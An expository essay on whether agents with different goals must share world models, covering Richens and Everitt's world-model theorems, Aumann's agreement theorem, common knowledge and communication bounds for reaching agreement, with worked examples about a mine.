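*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. A gap remains for agents whose goals refer only to observations. If every hidden state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know how the states change. Two such agents could disagree about the hidden states but would still predict the same observations, so they would have the same world model in the sense used here.

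### Agents that cope with a changed world

An agent with only one goal may also need an accurate model if it has to pursue that goal when the world changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. To keep the room warm after any such rewiring, an agent would have to know what each device does.

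*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem about causal models. A causal model describes how variables affect each other, and so what would happen if someone intervened on one of them. In the theorem, an agent with a known utility function makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. We can intervene on any variable, or choose between interventions at random with known probabilities. We tell the agent what we are doing and see what it chooses. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not making the best choice.

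Suppose rain floods a rich mine with probability f, whose true value is 0.5. A day's digging is worth 0.8 if the shaft is dry and nothing if it floods. We make it rain with probability β and otherwise drain the shaft, and A must choose between digging and farming before it sees the result. Digging is worth 0.8 × (1 − βf) and farming is worth 0.6, so A should switch to farming when βf reaches 0.25. If we raise β gradually and A switches at β = 0.5, then A is acting on the correct value of f.

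B values farming at only 0.1, so it digs throughout this experiment. Suppose instead that we make it rain with probability β and otherwise flood the shaft ourselves. Digging is then worth 0.8 × β(1 − f), and B switches from farming to digging at β = 0.25, which again gives f = 0.5. The agents need different experiments because their preferences differ, but both need the same value of f to choose well.

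These single decisions are informative, unlike those in the previous theorem, because the agent compares unknown probabilities with known ones and we know how much it values each outcome.

Richens and Everitt prove that a perfect agent's choices under all these interventions determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, including indirect causes and variables the agent can't observe. This holds for almost all problems of this kind, provided that changes in the environment can change the best choice. If the agent's regret is small, the error in the model is at most roughly proportional to that regret. With a regret of up to 0.02, A could switch anywhere between β = 0.45 and β = 0.55, which corresponds to values of f from 0.45 to 0.56. B could switch anywhere between β = 0.2 and β = 0.3, or values of f from 0.38 to 0.58, so B can use a cruder model of flooding than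 A. An agent with a larger regret may miss weak causal links altogether.

### How much room is left for different models

The theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. If soil acidity affects the harvest A wants but nothing B wants, A has to model it and B doesn't. Robust agents with different goals can therefore model different variables, but they can't seriously contradict each other about variables that affect both their utilities, because both must be close to the truth about those.

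This common ground grows as agents' plans share more steps. If A sells its harvest and B sells its ore at the same market, both have to know the road there. In Richens and colleagues' proof, competence at n suitably chosen goals is enough to recover one probability, so an agent doesn't have to be competent at every possible goal. So if A and B can both plan long series of journeys on the road, they must have similar models of it. But they can still disagree about gold in the river, which neither agent's plans involve.

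Letcher and colleagues calculate how many goals it takes to rule out all but one value-equivalent model. They assume that we know the agent's rewards, its policy and its estimate of the total reward from each action. In a finite environment without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough, although a reward at just one place may not be, as in the maze. If a finite environment has randomness, almost any set of reward functions is enough if it has as many functions as there are states. In some environments with four or more states, no single reward function is enough, even if we have the agent's estimates for every policy and every discount factor.

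Letcher and colleagues also compared two agents with different goals in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill by rocking back and forth. One agent trained to reach four positions and the other to reach four velocities. The models they recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, in squared error.

This is striking evidence for a common model, but it may not generalise. The car's position depends on its velocity, and its velocity depends on the slope where it is, so neither agent could leave out what the other needed. The field and the shaft are not connected in this way. The recovery method may also have contributed to the similarity. When an agent's estimates are consistent with several models, the simplest version of the method picks one that depends on the method's starting guess. The two recovered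 models share most of their errors, which is suspicious.

An agent can also be competent at many goals without knowing the answer to every causal question. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal if it knows how each action changes the state, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Two general agents could therefore agree about the effects of their own actions but disagree about what would happen if an outsider intervened.

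Neither theorem requires an agent to be general or robust. An agent that can store only two numbers can manage the field or the shaft but not both, and it has no reason to want more storage if the world and its goal never change.

### Beliefs or preferences?

Both theorems assume we know the agent's goal. If we also have to infer the goal, agents with the same model can appear to have different models.

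Suppose agent C takes part in the first flooding experiment, in which we make it rain with probability β and otherwise drain the shaft. C switches to farming at β = 0.25, whereas A switched at 0.5. If C has A's utilities, it must believe that rain always floods the mine. But C may agree with A that rain floods the mine half the time, and dislike flooded shafts more than A does. If a day in a flooded shaft is worth −0.8 to C, then digging at β = 0.25 is worth 0.875 × 0.8 − 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as farming.

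C's utility is state-dependent because a day without ore is worth less to C when the shaft is flooded than when it is dry. Karni raised this possibility against Savage. Levine notes that one cannot recover both a goal and a model from behaviour without further assumptions.

One such assumption is that C believes us about the probabilities we set. We can then flood the shaft ourselves with probability β and otherwise drain it, so that C's beliefs about rain don't matter. If C has A's utilities, it will switch to farming at β = 0.25. If it hates flooded shafts, it will switch at 0.125. Once we know C's utilities, we can use the first experiment to work out what it believes about rain. An observer who can only watch C on ordinary days can't do this.

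Richens and colleagues' main theorem partly avoids the problem because its bound depends on how often the agent succeeds, whatever the agent's motives. If an agent raises the blue flag because it likes blue, it will succeed less often, so δ will be higher and the bound will be wider. But to measure δ we have to know the best possible chance of success, which depends on the probabilities we were trying to recover.

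They also describe a version in which the agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own model, and show that their method then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. We would need this version to compare two agents' beliefs, but an agent's preferences can distort the estimates. Suppose that success is worth 1 to an agent and raising the blue flag is worth an extra 0.3. With ten days of digging, it switches to the red flag at 9 finds instead of 8, and we estimate its probability of ore as 0.85 instead of 0.75. With 100 days, it switches at 82 instead of 80, and the estimate rises only from 0.795 to 0.815. Longer goals therefore reduce the distortion, unless the agent cares more about the flag than about success. In that case it always raises the blue flag, and we learn nothing about its beliefs.

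## Aumann's theorem: same prior, private information

A and B could settle many of their disagreements about the mine by sharing records, and often by sharing only their opinions. Suppose both start with probability 0.5 that the mine is rich, then dig on different days and keep their results private. A has had one more ore day than barren days, a lead of one, so its probability is 0.8. B has a lead of two, so its probability is 16/17, or about 0.94. When B announces 0.94, A can work out B's lead. Their combined lead is three, which makes the odds 4³ = 64 to 1, so A moves to 0.985. When A announces this, B can work out A's lead and also moves to 0.985.

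The two agents agree on a probability higher than either began with, because each treats the other's opinion as evidence about what the other has seen. Aumann's theorem concerns agents who reason about each other in this way.

### Partitions and common knowledge

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) begins with a set of possible states of the world. A full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. Two people have a common prior if they have the same probability distribution p over the states before either gets private information.

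Each person also has an information partition, which divides the states into cells that don't overlap and together contain every state. The person learns only which cell contains the true state. If one of Bob's cells is {1, 2, 3} and the true state is 1, he knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. His posterior for an event is the prior probability of the part of the event inside his cell, divided by the prior probability of the cell.

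A person knows an event if it includes every state in that person's cell. Common knowledge requires much more than both people knowing the event. Suppose two children with muddy foreheads can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But neither knows that the other knows this, because each thinks her own forehead might be clean, in which case the other child would see no mud. If a teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, this becomes common knowledge. When neither child immediately claims to be muddy, each can work out that she is. Aaronson tells the story with 100 children in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*.

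With finitely many states, we can find what is common knowledge without checking endless levels of "knows that the other knows". Liang imagines an ant that starts at the true state. From any state, it can walk to any other state in the same cell of either person's partition. Let C be the set of states it can reach. An event is common knowledge if and only if it includes all of C.

### The theorem and its proof

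If two people have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives event A probability q₁ and the other gives it q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

The proof has three steps:

1. C is made up of whole cells of the first person's partition, because an ant that reaches one state in a cell can reach the others. The first person's posterior must be q₁ in each of these cells, or it would not be common knowledge.
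2. So for each of these cells D, p(A and D) = q₁ × p(D). Adding up these equations for all the cells in C gives p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C), which means that q₁ = p(A | C).
3. The same reasoning with the second person's cells gives q₂ = p(A | C), so q₁ = q₂.

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place, and published it "with some diffidence".

Two people with the same prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example, four states are equally likely. The first person's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The true state is 1, and the event is {1, 4}. The first person gives the event probability 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second person can't rule out state 3, where the first wouldn't know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors are therefore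 not common knowledge, so they can differ.

The proof doesn't use utilities, so the theorem applies even to people who want opposite things. But people with different goals may still act differently when their beliefs agree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) describe Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach's version of the theorem for actions. In one example, two detectives from the same police school investigate a murder separately and collect different clues. If it becomes common knowledge whom each plans to arrest, they must be planning to arrest the same person.

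This version requires both detectives to follow the same rule for turning information into actions. The rule must also be consistent. If it leads to the same arrest whatever a stain's blood type turns out to be, it must lead to that arrest before the laboratory tests the stain. A and B follow different rules because they have different goals, so it can be common knowledge that A farms and B digs even if both assign probability 0.5 to the mine being rich.

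### A conversation with nine states

People can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them in turn. In an example from Liang, adapted so that the speakers alternate, there are nine equally likely states. Bob's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Carly's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, and they announce their posteriors for the event {3, 4}, starting with Bob.

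| Speaker | Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | 4, where he would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Carly | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

The last two columns show what an outsider could work out from the announcements alone. Carly learns nothing about the state from Bob's first announcement, because she already knew that the state was between 1 and 4 and that he would say 1/3. He learns nothing from her reply either. But if Bob's cell had been {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from her reply that the state was 4 and changed his answer to 1. So when he repeats 1/3, she learns that the state isn't 4, and her probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

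Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall their 1982 proof that every conversation of this kind ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. Announcements can't rule out states forever, so eventually neither person's next announcement would rule out any more. Their posteriors are then common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give an example in which two people take turns stating a probability. Each says 1/4 twice, and then both switch to 3/4. They prove that any finite series of opinions could come from two Bayesians with a common prior, unless one of them claims to be certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. So someone reading a transcript of a long, stubborn argument usually can't conclude that the speakers are irrational or had different priors.

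Agreement may also take people further from the truth. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists both start by assigning probability 0.75 to a false proposition. They run separate experiments, exchange opinions and agree on 7/9, about 0.78.

All these conversations require honesty. Aumann notes that posteriors become common knowledge if people who trust each other share them. An agent that would gain by misleading its listener may not deserve this trust.

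### Agreeing without knowing the same things

Suppose A looks at one fair coin and B looks at another, and both see heads. We ask each of them for the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, and each would have said the same after seeing tails, so neither learns anything about the other's coin from the announcements. It is common knowledge that both assign probability 1/2 to a match, even though their combined information shows that the coins match.

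They also still have different world models. A is certain that its coin shows heads, while B gives this probability 1/2. Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement only about events for which the posteriors are common knowledge, and A and B have discussed only one event. If A also announces that it gives probability 1 to its own coin showing heads, B knows that the coins match. Agents who exchange opinions reach the same world model only if they discuss enough events to reveal everything relevant that each has seen.

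*We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper of the same name, explains why cases like this are rare in a mathematical sense. Its example uses dice, but coins work too. If both coins land heads with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, A says 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so B can tell what A saw. This requires exact announcements, because if A and B round to the nearest tenth, both say 0.5 and neither learns what the other saw.

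Whether people can get stuck like this also depends on the question. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, ask when people with some common prior could have common knowledge that they share a probability strictly between 0 and 1. With finitely many states, this is possible if and only if there is a state in which it is common knowledge that neither person knows the answer. "Do the coins match?" meets this condition, but "Does A's coin show tails and B's show heads?" does not, because A knows the answer is no whenever its own coin shows heads. If A and B discuss the second question, they always end up with the right answer.

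People who already have the same opinion can also learn from each other. In another example from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one toss, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, each gives probability 0.9 to the coin favouring heads. When one announces this, the other moves to about 0.94, because they may have seen different tosses. If they also told each other which toss they saw, they would end up at 0.9 if it was the same toss and at about 0.99 if it wasn't.

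### Four hidden assumptions

Scientists and jurors often disagree after long and sincere discussion. This might seem to show that they have different priors. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Aumann's proof uses four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. All four must be common knowledge:

- which prior the people share
- that each of them updates by conditioning
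- that whenever one of them knows something, that person knows that they know it
- that they update only on truths

Lederman illustrates a failure of the first assumption with two people, Evens and Odds, and six states. Evens has the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and a prior that makes all six states equally likely. Odds has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. In states 1, 2 and 3, Odds has the same prior as Evens. In states 4, 5 and 6, Odds has a prior that gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five states.

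The true state is 1, and the question is whether the state is even. Evens gives this probability 1/2 in every cell. Odds gives it probability 1/3 in the cell {1, 2, 3} and also in the cell {4, 5, 6}, where (1/9 + 1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3. So it is common knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3.

In the true state, Odds and Evens have the same prior and both condition correctly. Odds knows that they have the same prior, but can't rule out state 3, where Evens would think that the state might be 4 and that Odds might have the other prior. If it were common knowledge that Odds always used Evens's prior, they would reach agreement. Odds would have said 2/3 in states 4, 5 and 6, so Odds's announcement of 1/3 would rule those states out. Evens would then have said 0 in state 3, so Evens's reply of 1/2 would rule out state 3, and Odds would move to 1/2.

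This example is rather contrived, and Lederman concedes that his finite examples about priors and updating feel artificial. A failure of the fourth assumption is much easier to imagine. Suppose B is certain that the mine is rich, and B is right, but A thinks B might be equally certain even if the mine were poor. Then A can stay at 0.8 and B at 1, even when both figures are common knowledge. A's suspicion that B might have made a mistake is enough to prevent agreement, even though B hasn't made one.

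The third assumption can fail when people's senses are imprecise. In Lederman's example, someone looks at a distant rectangle and can't distinguish lengths that differ by less than 0.6 cm. She may know roughly how tall it is without knowing that she knows this.

Partitions also make the demanding assumption that agents know what they don't know. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, cites a proof by Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson that the knowledge of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't meet this condition. Bonanno and Nehring report that Dov Samet proved a version of Aumann's theorem that doesn't need it, as long as agents know only truths and know what they know.

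### When common knowledge is only approximate

Common knowledge can be hard to reach. Liang describes Ariel Rubinstein's example of two people whose computers automatically confirm every email, then confirm the confirmations, and so on. Each email has a small chance of getting lost. However many arrive, the person whose computer sent the last one can't be sure that it got through, so the original message never becomes common knowledge. In Rubinstein's game, a player who acts on the message suffers a loss if the other player doesn't act too. If the players take the safe action when there is no message, in equilibrium they also take it after any number of confirmations.

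Agreement about probabilities is less fragile. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements remain impossible under a weaker form of common knowledge. The paper also covers people who reveal only a range for their posteriors. If it is common knowledge that one person's posterior is between 0.6 and 0.7, the other's can't be commonly known to lie between 0.8 and 0.9. As in Aumann's proof, the probability of the event given C is an average of each person's posteriors over the cells in C, so it must lie within both ranges. But two people whose ranges overlap, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.65 to 0.75, may never learn whether they agree exactly.

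### Should rational people have the same prior?

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, rational people have a common prior, and any difference in their opinions must come from a difference in their information. A common prior is a much stronger requirement than the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which allows one person to start with probability 0.01 that a mine is rich and another with 0.99.

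Aumann accepted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard unpleasant information. People who do this aren't conditioning on everything they saw, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

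The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the common prior often refers to a moment that never existed. Two adults who meet for the first time have never had the same information, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to have started with the same probabilities. One reply is to define a common prior in terms of people's present beliefs. Lederman describes Yossi Feinberg's result that, under certain conditions, a group's beliefs can come from a common prior if and only if their expectations agree for a certain class of random quantities. In that case, an outsider can't make a sure profit by arranging bets among them. This definition gives the common-prior assumption a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that violating it is irrational.

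Robin Hanson offered a different defence in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), based on what people believe about how they got their priors. Suppose two sisters have different priors about a mine because one of them inherited a gene for optimism. Both accept that the gene has nothing to do with where ore lies. Hanson argues that the optimist can't consistently keep her prior, because she would have to believe that she would have been less optimistic only in situations where the mine was less likely to be rich. In his view, Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

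The same argument applies to priors that come from goals. If an agent expects the mine to be rich because it likes ore, and it would have liked ore just as much if the mine were poor, it should give up that part of its optimism. This would remove one of the ways goals can affect beliefs. But Hanson's condition is an addition to Bayes' rule, so an agent can condition perfectly on everything it sees without ever asking where its prior came from. The sisters also have to agree about where their priors came from. If the optimist thinks her gene spread because optimists tended to be right about mines, she has a reason to keep her prior.

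If people have different priors, exchanging opinions may not bring them any closer to agreement. Suppose one person assigns probability 0.01 to a mine being rich, another assigns 0.99, and it is common knowledge that neither has any data. Each already knows that the other disagrees because of a different prior, so neither learns anything about the mine from hearing the other's opinion, and they would have to dig to reach agreement.

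Aumann's proof shows how large such a disagreement can be. If the two people have priors p₁ and p₂, the same steps give q₁ = p₁(A | C) and q₂ = p₂(A | C). So posteriors that are common knowledge can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two priors conditioned on C. They are equal if the priors give A the same probability given C, even if the priors differ elsewhere. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, build an agreement theorem from conditional probabilities, without assuming a common prior or partitions.

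Ziv Hellman proved that if two priors are within ε of each other, on a measure he defined, then posteriors that are common knowledge are also within ε. The measure matters because priors that look close at the start may not be close given C. Suppose one person starts with probability 0.001 that the mine is rich and another starts with 0.01, a difference of 0.009. They then watch the mine together until days of ore outnumber barren days by four, which multiplies both their odds by 256. Their probabilities are now about 0.20 and 0.72. Both are common knowledge, so more talk won't bring them closer, though more digging will.

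## How much communication agreement takes

The conversation with nine states took only four announcements. Agents who have each seen thousands of results might need far more, and might also take too long to work out what to say. Either problem could keep even honest agents with a common prior from agreeing within their lifetimes. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson proved that the length of the conversation is not such an obstacle, though he had initially conjectured that it was.

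### Why the conversation can be short

Suppose A and B have a common prior, and each has n bits of private information. They take turns announcing their current expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a mine is rich. They (ε, δ)-agree if the probability that their expectations differ by more than ε is at most δ. Aaronson proves that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to (ε, δ)-agree.

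The agents need at most 1,000 messages to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9, and at most 64 to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4. These bounds don't depend on n, so they are the same whether each agent has watched the mine for ten days or ten million. If the agents instead had to calculate a randomly chosen function of everything they knew, even approximately, the number of bits they had to exchange would grow in proportion to n. Agreement takes less communication because the agents only have to match each other, even if both are wrong.

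The proof depends on how A expects B to respond. Suppose each has dug for one day, on different days, and A found ore. A announces a probability of 0.8 that the mine is rich. A sees a 0.68 chance that B also found ore, in which case B will move to 16/17, and a 0.32 chance that B didn't, in which case B will move to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, so A expects B's next figure to equal A's own, on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. In an ordinary argument, she would expect him to move to perhaps 10% or 15%, but if they were Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%.

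B's new probability is therefore A's probability plus a step that A can't predict, which raises the average square of the probability. Before A speaks, the average square of A's probability, over the two results A might have had, is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. After A speaks, the average square of B's probability is about 0.382. The increase, about 0.042, equals the average squared gap between A's announcement and B's new probability. In general, if the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, a message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

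An exact probability can have endless decimal places, so a few messages could in principle carry a huge amount of information. Aaronson rules this out with a version that uses two-bit messages. The agents imagine a listener, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no data of his own. An agent sends "high" if its expectation is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The bound has the same form, but his proof multiplies it by 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. It guarantees agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4 only after about 197,000 messages.

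### When exact announcements are wasteful

Some conversations take nearly 1/ε² messages. In Aaronson's example, A has a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and B has a list y₁, y₂, …, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The quantity they discuss depends on the sum x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …, with each term multiplied by 2ε. An agent that knows only one number in a product expects the product to be zero. When A's announcement reveals x₁, B can add x₁y₁ to its estimate but A can't. B's reply reveals y₁, so A can add both x₁y₁ and y₁x₂, but B can't add y₁x₂ because it doesn't know x₂. Each message therefore removes one difference between their estimates and creates another of the same size.

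The agents can do better by making their messages gradually less reliable. Each sends the first few numbers on its list, replacing a growing share of them with random ones further down. When they stop, the agents disagree slightly about many terms instead of completely about one, and because the small disagreements have random signs, they mostly cancel. Each agent then needs to send only one message, and its length doesn't depend on ε.

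Aaronson's best lower bound for all methods of communication is much smaller, on the order of log(1/ε) bits. Suppose A and B each hold a private number and want to estimate the average of the two. Each has to learn the other's number to within roughly ε, which takes about log(1/ε) bits because every extra binary digit halves the error. Aaronson left open whether any problem requires a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε.

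All these guarantees use probabilities from the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one of the few in which the agents' conversation lasts much longer. The agents may also nearly agree at one step and disagree sharply at the next, because the bound only guarantees near-agreement at some step.

### The cost of working out what to say

If a state of the world consists of 10,000 bits, a prior has to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. Aaronson therefore assumes only that the agents can calculate the quantity for any particular state, and that they can draw random states from their own posterior and from the posterior the other would have. They estimate expectations by averaging the quantity over these samples.

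Sampling fails when an expectation lies almost exactly on the boundary between "high" and "medium", because a tiny error then changes the message. To avoid this, the agents add a little random noise to what they announce. With this noise, agreement takes at most 2/(δε²) messages, and agents who sample can closely imitate the conversation perfect Bayesians would have. Even a referee with unlimited computing power who sees the agents' data and the whole transcript can hardly tell the two kinds of agent apart.

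The number of samples doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 when ε and δ are both 1/4. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out a similar bound for two agents with a common prior, with ε and δ equal to 1/2 and a referee who is easy to fool, and gets a number with about 19 trillion digits. This is how much one method might need, and other methods might need less. Still, with a bound this large, Aaronson's theorem settles the question of computing time only in principle.

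Robin Hanson had already considered agents who fall short of the Bayesian ideal, in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A "Bayesian wannabe" can't do all of a Bayesian's calculations but can make sense of what the results would be. In Aaronson's summary, if two wannabes agree to disagree about something that depends on the state of the world, then under certain assumptions they must also disagree about something that doesn't. For example, A and B might have the same survey of a mine but different estimates of what a long formula gives for the survey's figures. They could settle that disagreement by doing more arithmetic, without any more digging.

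Goals can affect disagreements of this kind, since an agent with little time or memory will use it on what matters most to that agent. Hanson's result doesn't include a procedure for bringing the agents' beliefs together, even if they agree about every calculation.

### Calibration instead of a common prior

Another approach replaces Bayesian reasoning with calibration, which we can check against a forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a particular probability happen at that rate. On the days when it gives ore a 70% chance, for instance, ore turns up 70% of the time. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since someone who says 50% every day is calibrated at a mine that yields ore on half of all days.

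Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, use a stronger condition, conversation calibration. Each day, a person and a machine-learning model see different information about the same case, such as a patient, and take turns making forecasts. When they agree within ε, they stop and learn the outcome y. Suppose that in some round the model says v just after the person has said v′. Conversation calibration requires that, for every round and every such pair of forecasts,

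the sum of (v − y) over all the days on which this happens = 0.

The person must meet the same condition in turn. If both do so over enough days, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound, but the agents need no prior, and the outcomes needn't follow fixed probabilities.

This works because the average outcome must be 0.5 on days when the person says 0.8 and the model replies 0.5. Changing the forecast from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore lowers the average squared error on those days by 0.3² = 0.09. Every reply that differs from the previous forecast by more than ε lowers the error by more than ε², and the error can't fall below zero. Longer conversations therefore produce more accurate forecasts as well as agreement.

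A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically. An efficient algorithm can adjust any existing model to meet it approximately, but people are harder to adjust. The condition also requires a long series of cases with known outcomes, so it is little help in a dispute about a single event unless the two parties are Bayesians with a common prior.

### Exchanging recommendations

If a forecast contains d numbers, each between 0 and 1, the bound is d/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds for one number and 10,000 for ten.

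Collina and colleagues find that two parties can agree in fewer rounds by exchanging recommendations instead of forecasts. The person has a list of possible actions and a utility between 0 and 1 for each action and outcome. In each round, the speaker names the action that is best for the person according to the speaker's own forecast. The parties agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best. If the forecasts behind the recommendations are right on average for each pair of actions the parties name in succession, agreement takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds on a fraction 1 − δ of the days. This limit is 100 rounds in the example, and it doesn't depend on how many numbers the forecasts contain.

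The improvement comes from measuring progress in utility. If the model replaces the person's recommendation with one it forecasts to be better by more than ε, the replacement is better by more than ε on average, because the model's forecasts are right on average in such cases. Utility can't exceed 1, so there can be only about 1/ε such replacements, compared with 1/ε² for squared error.

Both parties have to use the same utility function. If B advises A about the mine using A's preferences, "dig" means that B puts the probability of ore above 0.6. If B uses its own preferences, "dig" means only that B's probability is above 0.1. Over many cases, A could learn from the outcomes what B's recommendations usually mean. But the two might never recommend the same action, even if they agreed about the ore.

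### When agreement also pools information

Agents can agree without combining what they know, as A and B did when each saw one of two coins and both gave a probability of 1/2 that the coins matched. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this cannot happen. It involves three sets of forecasting rules, which use only A's information, only B's, or both. If any rule that uses both beats the best constant forecast, then some rule that uses only A's or only B's information must also beat it, if only slightly. This must hold for every possible distribution of the data.

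Suppose a mine's output is (r + h)/2, where A sees r, B sees h, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.75 when r = 1 and 0.25 when r = 0, so A alone can beat a constant forecast. Now suppose the output is 1 when r = h and 0 otherwise, as with the coins. Neither A nor B alone can beat a constant forecast of 1/2, but together they could predict the output exactly.

The agents must also meet a stronger requirement than calibration. For each pair of successive forecasts, no rule in the speaker's own set may do better than the speaker's forecast on the days when that pair occurs. Collina and colleagues prove that the conversation then reaches forecasts at least as accurate as those of the best joint rule. For example, if a joint rule could beat the constant forecast of 0.6 over all the days when the agents agree on it, one of the agents would have a rule of its own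 that also beat it, which the requirement rules out.

Linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of information, meet the condition. If a weighted sum of both agents' information helps to predict the output, one of the agents must hold a piece that is correlated with the output. Two Bayesians with a common and correct prior who reach agreement therefore do at least as well as the best linear rule using all their combined information. With the two coins, the best linear forecast is also 1/2, so the guarantee holds but is useless. The result also assumes that both agents want accurate forecasts, since an agent that wanted the other to leave the mine would have no reason to meet the requirement.

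### Many agents and many questions

With more than two agents, messages may have to pass through intermediaries. Aaronson shows that if N agents share a prior and any two are at most d links apart, each pair can (ε, δ)-agree after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

Nayebi asks how the amount of communication needed grows when N people and AI systems, who may start with different priors, must agree about M separate quantities, such as how helpful or how harmless an answer is. He proves three lower bounds, each for the hardest problems of its kind. In this table, D is the number of possible states for each question. The prior distance ν is the smallest total change that would make two agents' priors identical.

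| How the agents communicate | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| In any way | MN² log(1/ε) |
| So that their beliefs end up closer together than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| By first constructing a common prior, with messages that change beliefs gradually | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The first bound is the most general, but it isn't large for modest numbers of agents and questions. Ten agents with 100 questions and ε = 0.1 would need around 33,000 bits, or about four kilobytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this bound supports that conclusion only if the number of separate values is astronomical. The bound also treats the questions as separate, so the agents may need much less communication if the answer to one question helps answer another.

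The factor of N² depends on how we count messages. The proof in an earlier and longer version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), uses a case with a uniform common prior and counts the bits for each pair of agents separately, which suits private conversations. But if everyone can hear every announcement, agents estimating the average of their private numbers each need to announce their number only once, so the total grows in proportion to N.

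The second bound adds little to the first, since Nayebi takes ν to be at most 1. The third can be enormous, because 100 yes-or-no features give D = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This bound applies to a narrower class of conversations, in which each bit can change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. This condition excludes exact announcements like Bob's in the conversation with nine states, which ruled some states out. Nayebi argues that realistic agents change their beliefs gradually, and he shows how to adapt a protocol with "high", "medium" and "low" messages to meet the condition with little extra communication.

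He also gives a procedure for reaching agreement without a common prior, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The agents exchange information until a single prior could explain all their beliefs, then continue from that prior. The proof relies on some message surprising at least one agent as long as the agents disagree. The two people in the last section who put the probability of a rich mine at 0.01 and 0.99 had no data to reveal, so no message could surprise either of them.

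Agreement takes still more work when agents have limited computing power and their priors differ only about rare events. Nayebi shows that if two agents learn by sampling and their priors differ by one part in a million, they may need about a million samples to find the difference. He recommends checking agreement where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of everywhere.

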